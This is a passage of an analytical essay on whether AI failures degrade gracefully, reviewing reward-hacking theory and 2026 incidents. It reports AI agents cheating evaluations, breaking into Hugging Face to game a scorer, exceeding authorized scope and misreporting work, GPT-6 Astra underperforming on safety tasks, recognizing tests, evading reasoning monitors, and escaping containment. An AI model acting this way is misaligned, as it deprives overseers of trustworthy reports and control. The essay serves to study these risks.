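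Suppose policies have deterministic results and a category contains three million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent then has a 95 percent chance of being able to reach at least one of them. The multiplier falls from a million to about 1.05, and the theorem no longer rules out a practical specification.

The researchers argue that generalization is unlikely to help this much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, the agent can reach either every outcome in a category or none, and the multiplier stays at a million. Which account is more accurate depends on the task. "The grid stays within its safety limits" describes many outcomes, and a capable agent could probably reach at least one. But a category broad enough to be reachable may be too broad to be safe, because people would not value all its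 outcomes equally. For example, one way to protect a grid is to cut off half its customers.

The theorem also assumes that preferences are independent of which results the agent can bring about. But engineers built the grid to deliver electricity, so its design is some evidence of what people want.

Both theorems guarantee a loss only when the proxy stays fixed. Developers can change a reward function when they see it fail, and Marklund and colleagues expect an agent to do better if it keeps learning about people's preferences while it works. They note that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once someone identifies it, but cannot list every possible failure in advance.

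Both theorems also assume very thorough optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot pushes its proxy as close to the maximum as resources allow. The agent in the information theorem knows its environment and selects the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. In practice, developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective produced by modern AI development, but acknowledge that such a model does not explicitly optimize an objective once it is in use. They leave the question of whether it behaves as if it does to future work.

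Neither theorem shows that any present AI system will cause a catastrophe, or how much further developers could optimize one before its true value began to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also leave out uncertainty about preferences, limits on human rationality and disagreement between people. Engineers can find the turning point in the waterworks example because they have a formula for the true value. For a real system, they would have to estimate the turning point from observed results, including results from weaker versions whose true value may still be rising with optimization.

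## Why an error in the goal can stay hidden in a weak system

Developers may see no sign of trouble in a weak version of a system even if its proxy objective is badly wrong, partly because the system cannot reach the outcomes on which the proxy and the true objective differ. It may lack the means, as the waterworks system did before the operators connected it to the reporting software, or it may compare too few plans to find the harmful one.

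The error also stays hidden while the proxy and the true objective score the system's usual behavior the same way. In mathematics, a program that checks only final answers measures reasoning well as long as the system gets its right answers by reasoning correctly. But as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out, such a checker gives a lucky guess with invented steps the same score as correct reasoning. The flaw shows only when the system starts to produce answers like that. Similarly, Ariane 4 flew safely because its trajectory never took the unprotected value past the limit.

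A capable system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment.

### One harmful option in a million

Suppose that one plan in a million is harmful but gets the highest proxy score. A system draws $n$ plans at random and carries out the one that scores best, so it does harm whenever the draw contains at least one harmful plan. The probability of that is

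$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |

The proxy and the share of harmful plans are the same in every row. A draw of a million plans contains one harmful plan on average, but some draws contain several and 37 percent contain none.

Suppose evaluators run 100 tests in which the system compares 1,000 plans each time, and nothing goes wrong. A sound proxy would always produce this result, but a proxy with the one-in-a-million flaw would also produce it 90.5 percent of the time, because the tests cover only 100,000 plans. Evaluators who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the chance of a sound proxy at 52.5 percent. If they then let the system compare a million plans, its first decision has a 30 percent chance of being harmful.

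More tests would help, since an evaluator who runs 3,000 of them has only a 5 percent chance of missing the flaw if it exists. But those tests cover three million plans, three times as many as the deployed system compares in a single decision. The calculation also assumes that plans in the tests resemble plans in use. The waterworks operators could not have learned what their system does with the reporting software from any number of tests in which it had no access to that software.

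Repeated sampling from real language models uncovers rare behavior in much the same way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When the researchers took one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 varied answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

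The larger Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but this order had changed after 1,000 samples per request. A small test can therefore mislead developers about which of two models is safer. However, no proxy selected these answers, so the experiment shows only that rare harmful outputs exist.

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by estimating how likely each query is to produce a dangerous answer, even if it has not yet done so, than by only counting failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and extrapolated from the highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Like the calculation for the 3,000 tests, their method assumes that test queries and later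 queries come from the same source.

### Sudden shifts in the 2022 simulations

Pan and colleagues used simulations to run an early systematic test of whether stronger systems expose errors that weaker ones do not. They tested nine faulty proxies in traffic, pandemic, glucose and Atari simulations. With five of them, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly. Some of the networks had only a few units per layer, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

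The proxies were wrong in three ways:

| Error in the proxy | Example | Cases in which true reward fell | Of these, sudden shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right aims, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 | 1 |
| Wrong quantity for an aim | Average speed in place of commute time | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| Too narrow a measurement | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 of 1 | 1 |

Wrong weights did the least damage, but nine cases are too few to establish a pattern.

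One of the sudden shifts occurred where an on-ramp joins a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slightly slowed highway traffic. Larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway did not have to slow down, but the people on the ramp were stuck.

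A gradual gain in ability can cause a sudden switch like this. Suppose merging earns 10 points on the proxy, and blocking the ramp earns 12 points multiplied by the system's level of control. At 80 percent control, blocking earns 9.6 points, so the system merges. At 85 percent, blocking earns 10.2 points, so the system blocks. The proxy score hardly changes at the switch in this example, but it rose rapidly in the simulations, which suggests that the smaller networks had failed to find or carry out a strategy that would have scored much better.

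The count of five depends on the choice of true objective. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a decline because they took the true objective to be the expected cost to a patient with little money. Many patients would prefer the larger network's treatment. But the count covers only changes in network size, so it leaves out the decline in the Atari game under longer training.

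In most cases the proxy reward had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, and the correlation was lower but still high after full training. Developers who checked only the correlation would have approved some of the proxies that caused the true reward to decline.

Pan and colleagues concluded that developers could not catch every such shift by extrapolating trends, so they tested three automatic detectors that compared each system's actions with those of a trusted system. The trusted system was a small or medium-sized network whose true reward people had found acceptable. The table gives the probability that a detector rated a randomly chosen harmful system more unusual than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 percent.

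| Simulation and error | Average difference, Jensen–Shannon | Average difference, Hellinger | Range of differences, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Highway merge, narrow measurement | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Highway merge, wrong quantity | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 45% | 60% | 88% |

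Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger both measure how far apart two sets of action probabilities are. Each detector did well on some tasks and close to guessing on at least one, so developers would need to know what sort of error they had to choose the right one. The detectors measure difference, not harm, so a system that acts unusually because it has found a better solution would also look suspicious. Each task involved only 10 to 23 systems, and one of the researchers decided which were harmful.

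### Does greater capability make it worse?

Experiments from 2026 give conflicting answers. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a threshold in language models much like those in the traffic simulations. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They also scored the programs on a complete set of tests that they did not use in training.

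A 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the faulty tests climbed to 86 percent, but its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent. By the end, about 65 percent of its solutions exploited a loophole, compared with 48 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 8 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same training. Someone who tried only the smallest model could easily have thought the reward was nearly sound.

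Beigi and colleagues then switched the reward for a copy of the 14-billion-parameter model, which was already exploiting the tests, to the complete set of tests. Exploits fell from 40 percent of solutions to 3 percent. When the researchers restored the faulty tests, the rate rose back above 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The correct reward had therefore suppressed the behavior without removing what the model had learned, and the model's solutions looked legitimate while that reward was in place.

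Pan and colleagues wrote that a sudden shift comes with little prior warning, but a result from Beigi and colleagues qualifies this. They asked their model direct questions about flawed solutions throughout its training. In its answers, the model identified the loopholes about 40 steps before it began to exploit them regularly.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to predict the training step at which at least half of a model's solutions would exploit a loophole. The exploit rate before training predicted this poorly, since a model that started with more exploits could take much longer to reach that point. But a simulator fitted to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model predicted the step for a 4-billion-parameter model, under eight different training plans, with a typical error of 11.3 percent. Estimates from five actual runs of each plan were off by 23.5 percent,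 because the timing varies widely between runs. The simulator is fitted to runs in which a detector has already caught the exploit, so it cannot predict when a model will discover a loophole that nobody knows about.

The clearest contrary result comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). It tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. All the models did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but those with higher scores on a general knowledge benchmark did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models.

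Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but it also includes failures that aren't exploits. A weak model may try to implement each feature properly but lack the skill to make them work together. Some cases were clearly exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. The shrinking gap is good evidence that better models write better programs, but weaker evidence that they exploit tests less.

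Other results from the same benchmark fit the idea that errors appear under heavier demands. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting the agents search longer did not close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

Task difficulty may explain part of the conflict. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), 13 models worked on tasks that they could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder versions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found a related pattern in training, where models stopped exploiting a loophole for a time and then returned to it. When the researchers made the tasks easier, one of the two models never returned to the loophole. When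 they limited how many correct solutions could count toward the training, both models returned to it sooner.

A more capable model can find more exploits, but it can also do more of the work honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating. Which effect is larger depends on the task. A weak model may cheat more than a strong one on hard tasks, and a strong model may look reliable until it gets a task it cannot do honestly.

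Comparisons between finished models cannot settle the question, because the models differ in too many ways. Thaman measured exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. The largest difference within one family was between DeepSeek-V3, at 0.6 percent, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 13.9 percent. Model size cannot account for this difference, because the two models have the same architecture and initial training. They differ in their later training, which for R1-Zero consisted of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, therefore does not infer any general effect of scale from such rates. Each model in Thaman's study also faced only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a rate of zero does not rule out rare exploits.

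Some of the older evidence is also limited because the behavior was rare. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of reward hacking and rates their combined evidence as a weak positive signal. In one, from 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in a setting they had not seen in training, but in less than 1 percent of attempts. According to the review, such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

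### From game exploits to GPT-5.6 Sol

Many early examples of reward hacking come from games. Pan and colleagues mention a game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders learned to run away endlessly, because nothing penalized them for leaving the play area. Another system that learned Pong from a reward model hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. In Pan and colleagues' own Atari game, some systems trained to survive without shooting used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

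Language models can show the same pattern. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents on the reward they could see in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test environments from 2017. That reward rose reliably, but a hidden safety score did not improve and sometimes got worse.

These exploits spoiled a game or a small experiment. By June 2026, exploits were also interfering with the measurement of what a leading model could do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored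 those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three rows use the same model and the same recorded attempts. METR had no attempts free of detected cheating on several of the most informative long tasks, so leaving out the cheating left it with no data for them. That resembles Thaman's finding about harder tasks, but METR did not test whether difficulty caused the cheating. It notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

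OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehavior was overt enough for it and OpenAI to notice, and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the incident on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

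The attack grew out of the agents' joint efforts to fool the program that scored the benchmark. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had solved each task as intended, and they looked for a way to pass that check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not implemented the check. The agents therefore attacked an outside company partly because of a false belief about their own evaluation. This is an exception to Soares's suggestion that false beliefs tend to limit the harm a system does.

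In one respect the incident resembles the hide-and-seek game, since in both cases the systems pursued a score by means that the designers had not intended. The hiders could only leave the play area of a simulation, whereas OpenAI's agents could affect computers belonging to someone else. But several circumstances besides the capability of the models contributed, and METR's account cannot separate their effects:

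- **Number of agents.** OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way to communicate, a single agent would almost certainly fail, but among 30,000 the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95 percent.
- **Network access.** The agents shared a service for installing software, which gave them a channel to one another. One agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others had joined it within a few hours.
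- **Impossible tasks.** Some tasks had no solution, by mistake, so the agents working on them had no honest way to pass.
- **Choice of models.** The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.
- **Subject of the test.** The benchmark itself asked agents to break into software.

METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long records, and its data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Nobody has published results from the same evaluation with weaker models under the same conditions, which would be the most direct way to find out how much capability mattered.

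Pan and colleagues define optimization power broadly enough that the number of agents and their access to a network count as forms of it, because both expand what the agents can find and do. Operators can increase either one without retraining the model. A test that finds no problem in one isolated agent is therefore a poor guide to what thousands of connected agents will do with the same model and score.

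## The case against relying on graceful degradation, premise by premise

People can keep using a worn pump because the damage does little harm at first, shows early and leaves time for a repair. The argument against expecting the same of AI systems has five premises, each of which contradicts an assumption engineers rely on when they run a machine with worn parts.

| Premise | What it denies |
|---|---|
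| Any practical objective contains some error, and a small error can cause a large loss | The loss stays roughly in proportion to the damage |
| Stronger systems pursue the erroneous objective more effectively | A damaged part does not gain power to do harm |
| Behavior at low power gives too little warning | A detectable warning comes well before any severe loss |
| Correction becomes harder as capability grows | People can still repair the system once they have the warning |
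| Copies and monitors may share the error | The failures of different parts are independent |

Repair is part of the definition of graceful degradation, not one of the four conditions engineers use to achieve it. But a warning is of little use to operators who cannot act on it.

### Any practical objective contains some error

Hardly anyone disputes the first half of this premise. Designers leave things out of a proxy, and a model fitted to human judgements learns the mistakes in those judgements. But pumps are imperfect too, and a town can manage with one that delivers 98 percent of its rated flow. Errors in the goal threaten graceful degradation only if small ones can cause large losses.

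That further claim is usually called the fragility of value. In Carlsmith's version, if a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) is slightly wrong, the long-term outcome it scores highest is probably close to worthless according to the right one. The theorems on incomplete proxies support this when nothing stops the things the proxy omits from declining, but optimizing a proxy that is nearly right about every outcome loses little value.

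Yudkowsky, who introduced the idea, no longer relies heavily on it. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he writes that current technology is too crude to produce such a small error. He expects a system to get parts of its goal roughly right on the training data, but to give its highest score to an outcome far from anything its developers hoped for.

Carlsmith grants that slightly wrong values are dangerous in a system that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but he objects that developers do not need to build one. He aims for a system that follows instructions safely, which includes not resisting shutdown or seizing power, rather than what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign", an AI whose values are so exact that people could let it optimize the whole future without correcting it. He thinks the safety of an instruction-following system would depend mainly on its motives about actions and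 much less on which outcomes it prefers.

A person with a rule against lying asks whether a particular statement would be a lie. She does not try to minimize the number of lies in the world, and she may refuse to tell one now even if refusing leads her to tell five later. Her rule filters out some options, and she chooses among the rest on other grounds.

Carlsmith argues that errors in a standard matter less when it is used as a filter than when it is used as a target. An image classifier can recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs even though its criteria differ somewhat from ours. Doctored images that fool the classifier but not people show this difference. If a program searched for the image the classifier rated most catlike, the difference would matter more, because the search would move toward images that the classifier and people judge differently.

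Carlsmith makes a similar point about "schmonesty", an invented concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. A system that cares about schmonesty may still refuse to lie whenever it matters, much as two honest people can disagree about strange hypothetical cases and both be trustworthy. Even the most schmonest possible action would probably not involve taking over the world, whereas power helps with almost any long-term goal. People have argued that value is fragile, but Carlsmith has seen no comparable argument that slightly wrong criteria for corrigible behavior lead to catastrophe.

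He also thinks the theoretical argument for fragility may prove too much. It would also apply to two people whose values differ slightly, or to one person at two ages, and few of us think that handing power to a friend with slightly different values would destroy everything we care about. He concedes that the argument can be defended on the grounds that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from one another.

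The reply to Carlsmith starts from the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, which he raises himself. If a rule blocks one harmful route to a goal, a system that still pursues the goal may take the closest route the rule doesn't block. For example, if the waterworks operators forbid their maintenance system to close fault reports unread, it could open each report for a thousandth of a second and then close it.

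The more harmful plans there are, the more likely it is that at least one gets past an imperfect filter. Suppose a learned filter has a 1 percent chance of wrongly passing each harmful plan, independently of the others, and every harmful plan scores higher on the proxy than any honest one. A system that searches all the plans for the highest proxy score will choose a harmful one if any pass the filter.

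| Harmful plans within reach | Chance that at least one passes the filter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, but its errors are tolerable only when the system has few harmful options. Real errors would not be independent. That could help, because a filter that is roughly right about what counts as harmful might reject all thousand plans for the same reason. It could also hurt, if a single flaw in the filter lets a whole class of harmful plans through.

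Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit a system's harmful options as well as its motives, and he is more hopeful about systems of intermediate capability, whose options are easier to limit. He also warns that a system will break a rule that has too little weight whenever the goal is attractive enough, and that giving the rule too much weight makes the system too cautious to be useful.

Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, and says he was speaking only for himself. Despite his objection, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to refuse power. The objection refutes the claim that any error in a system's motives is fatal, but the size of the loss still depends on how much the system can do, unlike the loss from a worn impeller.

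### Stronger systems pursue the erroneous objective more effectively

In a supply-chain attack, an intruder plants malicious code in software that other people install. The UK government's AI Security Institute counted such attacks in simulated cybersecurity exercises where they were not authorized. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed none, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

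The figures are consistent with the premise but do not prove it. AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, used a smaller set for GPT-5.5, and noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced the behavior. Completing an attack also takes skill, so a weaker model might have tried and failed. The figures also do not show whether Astra was steadily pursuing a wrong goal or behaving erratically.

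If erratic behavior explains most failures of capable systems, the premise is in trouble, because a system that pursues nothing consistently does not pursue a wrong objective effectively. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this possibility by dividing models' errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error a model repeats on every attempt, and variance is the error that changes between attempts. The researchers treat bias as the sign of a system that consistently pursues the wrong thing. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

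For multiple-choice questions, they write $y$ for the correct answer and $f$ for the probabilities the model gives to the options on one attempt. The average prediction $\bar f$ comes from averaging the logarithms of those probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Then

$$\text{Bias}^2 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y \,\|\, \bar f), \qquad \text{Variance} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f \,\|\, f)\big]$$

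Suppose a question has two options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on half its attempts and 0.1 on the other half. Its average error is 1.20. Its average prediction is an even split, which has an error of 0.69, so the bias is 0.69 and the variance is 0.51, which makes error-incoherence 42 percent. Another model that gives the right option a probability of 0.3 every time has the same error of 1.20, but all of it is bias, so its error-incoherence is zero.

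Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and, in most experiments, gave it the same task at least 30 times with different random sampling. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, all of which date from 2025. The tasks were of four kinds:

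- **Multiple-choice tests.** GPQA covers science, and MMLU covers general knowledge.
- **Programming.** In SWE-bench, models fix reported problems in real software, and the researchers recorded which automated tests the code passed on each attempt.
- **Safety questions.** These ask, for example, how a model would respond to being disconnected. Some had answer options, and others were open-ended. For the open-ended ones there is no correct answer to measure bias against, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied.
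- **An artificial optimizer.** The researchers trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical valley.

The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To control for it, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, split at the median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups had similar accuracy.

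Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, however, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. Among the networks that imitated an optimizer, larger ones reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned where the lowest point was before learning to keep moving toward it over many steps.

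The paper also reports a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments because it only measures people's impressions.

Hägele and colleagues then looked for ways to make errors more consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget lowered error-incoherence slightly, except for Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than the natural difference between long and short attempts. Combining answers worked better. They collected 320 o4-mini answers to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change.

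For example, if the squared bias is 0.04 and the variance is 0.06, the total error is 0.10. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.002 and the total error to 0.042, nearly all of it bias. An agent that acts in the world usually cannot undo an action and try again, so averaging has limited use there.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, many AI failures will resemble random hardware failures more than design faults, and ordinary engineering methods such as redundancy will work better than the argument implies.

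However, error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance from 0.20 to 0.06, error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 percent. This percentage doesn't measure how much harm the remaining bias could do.

More importantly, the researchers believe their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification. The correct answer to a science question is what the designers wanted. For cases where the training objective itself is wrong, they divide bias further:

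$$\text{Bias} = \text{Bias}_{\text{mesa}} + \text{Bias}_{\text{spec}}$$

The first term is the average departure of a model's behavior from its training objective. The second is the departure of that objective from the one its designers intended. Greater capability may shrink variance and the first term toward zero, but it does not reduce the second. The researchers worry that misspecification would then account for most of the error, so they think their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important. They did not test this prediction about misspecification, but it concerns exactly the case that the premise describes.

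Inconsistency also offers less protection when something selects among a system's outputs. Averaging 1,000 erratic plans cancels much of their variation, but scoring them with a faulty proxy and carrying out the top one exploits it, because a wider spread includes more extreme plans. The model may be erratic while the system around it consistently favors whatever the proxy overrates. The premise is therefore most plausible where training or selection keeps pushing toward the proxy, and least plausible where a single agent must follow a plan through many actions.

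### Behavior at low power gives too little warning

Rare flaws seldom show up in weak systems, and some of Pan and colleagues' simulated systems changed their behavior suddenly as they grew. But developers have had plenty of warning about reward hacking in general. Researchers saw it in games years before it affected leading language models, and METR could detect GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating because much of it was overt.

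The best recent evidence against the premise is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behavior than its predecessor did. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and telling users about its work.

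Users would have noticed that the new version was also less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the difficulty as a choice between a more persistent model and one that reliably avoids unauthorized behavior. If OpenAI had looked only at completed tasks, it would have seen progress. But it also measured whether the model respected its limits, found that it had become worse at this, and held back the release.

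Testing before release caught the problem, but in the finished model at full strength rather than in a weaker system. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression, which suggests that earlier versions had not made the cause clear. AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did show a rising tendency to exceed limits, so engineers had some reason to expect trouble, but they had no curve from which to predict how much worse the next version would be.

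Another of GPT-6 Astra's failures had no visible precursor. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that on safety and alignment tasks, the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. The researchers then gave it matched programming tasks, described as either AI capabilities work or safety research. It met about 16 percent of a hidden list of requirements under the capabilities description and about 10 percent under the safety description. GPT-5.6 Sol had not shown this pattern.

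OpenAI has no evidence that Astra underperformed strategically. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi also quotes, thinks it may simply have judged the tasks dubious and avoided refusing them openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Whatever the cause, tests of the earlier model would have given no reason to expect the problem.

Tests may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, less than two months after shelving its predecessor, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the system card (OpenAI's report on the model's risks), as quoted in Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But it more often left known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognizing when it was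 being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Thezvi argues that similar scores on such evaluations mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the evaluations to become more misleading over time. Suppose, for example, that a model exceeds its limits in 5 percent of real tasks but stays within them in the 80 percent of tests it recognizes. Evaluators would then see violations in 1 percent of tests. If a later version recognized 96 percent of tests, it could exceed its limits in 25 percent of real tasks and still show violations in only 1 percent of tests.

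A model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily behave better during it, and the system card passages that thezvi quotes don't measure the size of any such effect. But a worn pump can't recognize an inspection at all, so its flow meter never gives a reassuring reading for that reason. The general premise is too strong, because developers did get a warning about GPT-6.1 Astra and acted on it. A narrower version still holds, which is that good results from a weaker model, or from tests that a stronger model can recognize, are poor evidence about the stronger model in use.

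### Correction becomes harder as capability grows

Correction can become harder because a capable system hides its errors or obstructs repairs, or because its developers become slower or less willing to intervene. Soares and colleagues were concerned mainly with systems that obstruct repairs. The pauses of 2026 mainly provide evidence about how quickly and willingly developers intervene.

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got through a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. By September 25, the company had paused training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any other use of them that involved tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that this was the second halt in three months and that OpenAI expects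 to "hit pause" again as more problems emerge.

Training resumed on October 1, which OpenAI counts as 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they weren't supposed to contact. OpenAI patched the software and tightened its network. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

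Anthropic went further in one respect by acting without an incident to prompt it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and that Amodei promised a longer delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January.

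Commercial pressure did not prevent all such pauses. But the pauses don't refute most of the premise, because no report describes a model that tried to stop its developers from pausing. The developers halted a training run and later restarted it, which is only weak evidence that they could halt a system that foresaw the halt and had a reason to prevent it.

Even without resistance, stopping the run took time. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 15 minutes after the September model's behavior began, and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a kill switch also failed. A pump that loses 2 percent of its capacity a year barely changes in two and a half hours, but an agent that can use software around the clock may do a great deal in that time,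 although OpenAI contained this incident.

Most of the repairs were also to the barriers around the models. Patching a network doesn't change a model's tendency to look for a way through. Changing that tendency is harder to confirm because a correction may only suppress it, as Beigi and colleagues found. OpenAI kept working on the behavior that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but the card for its successor still records more omitted obstacles than the card for GPT-6 Astra.

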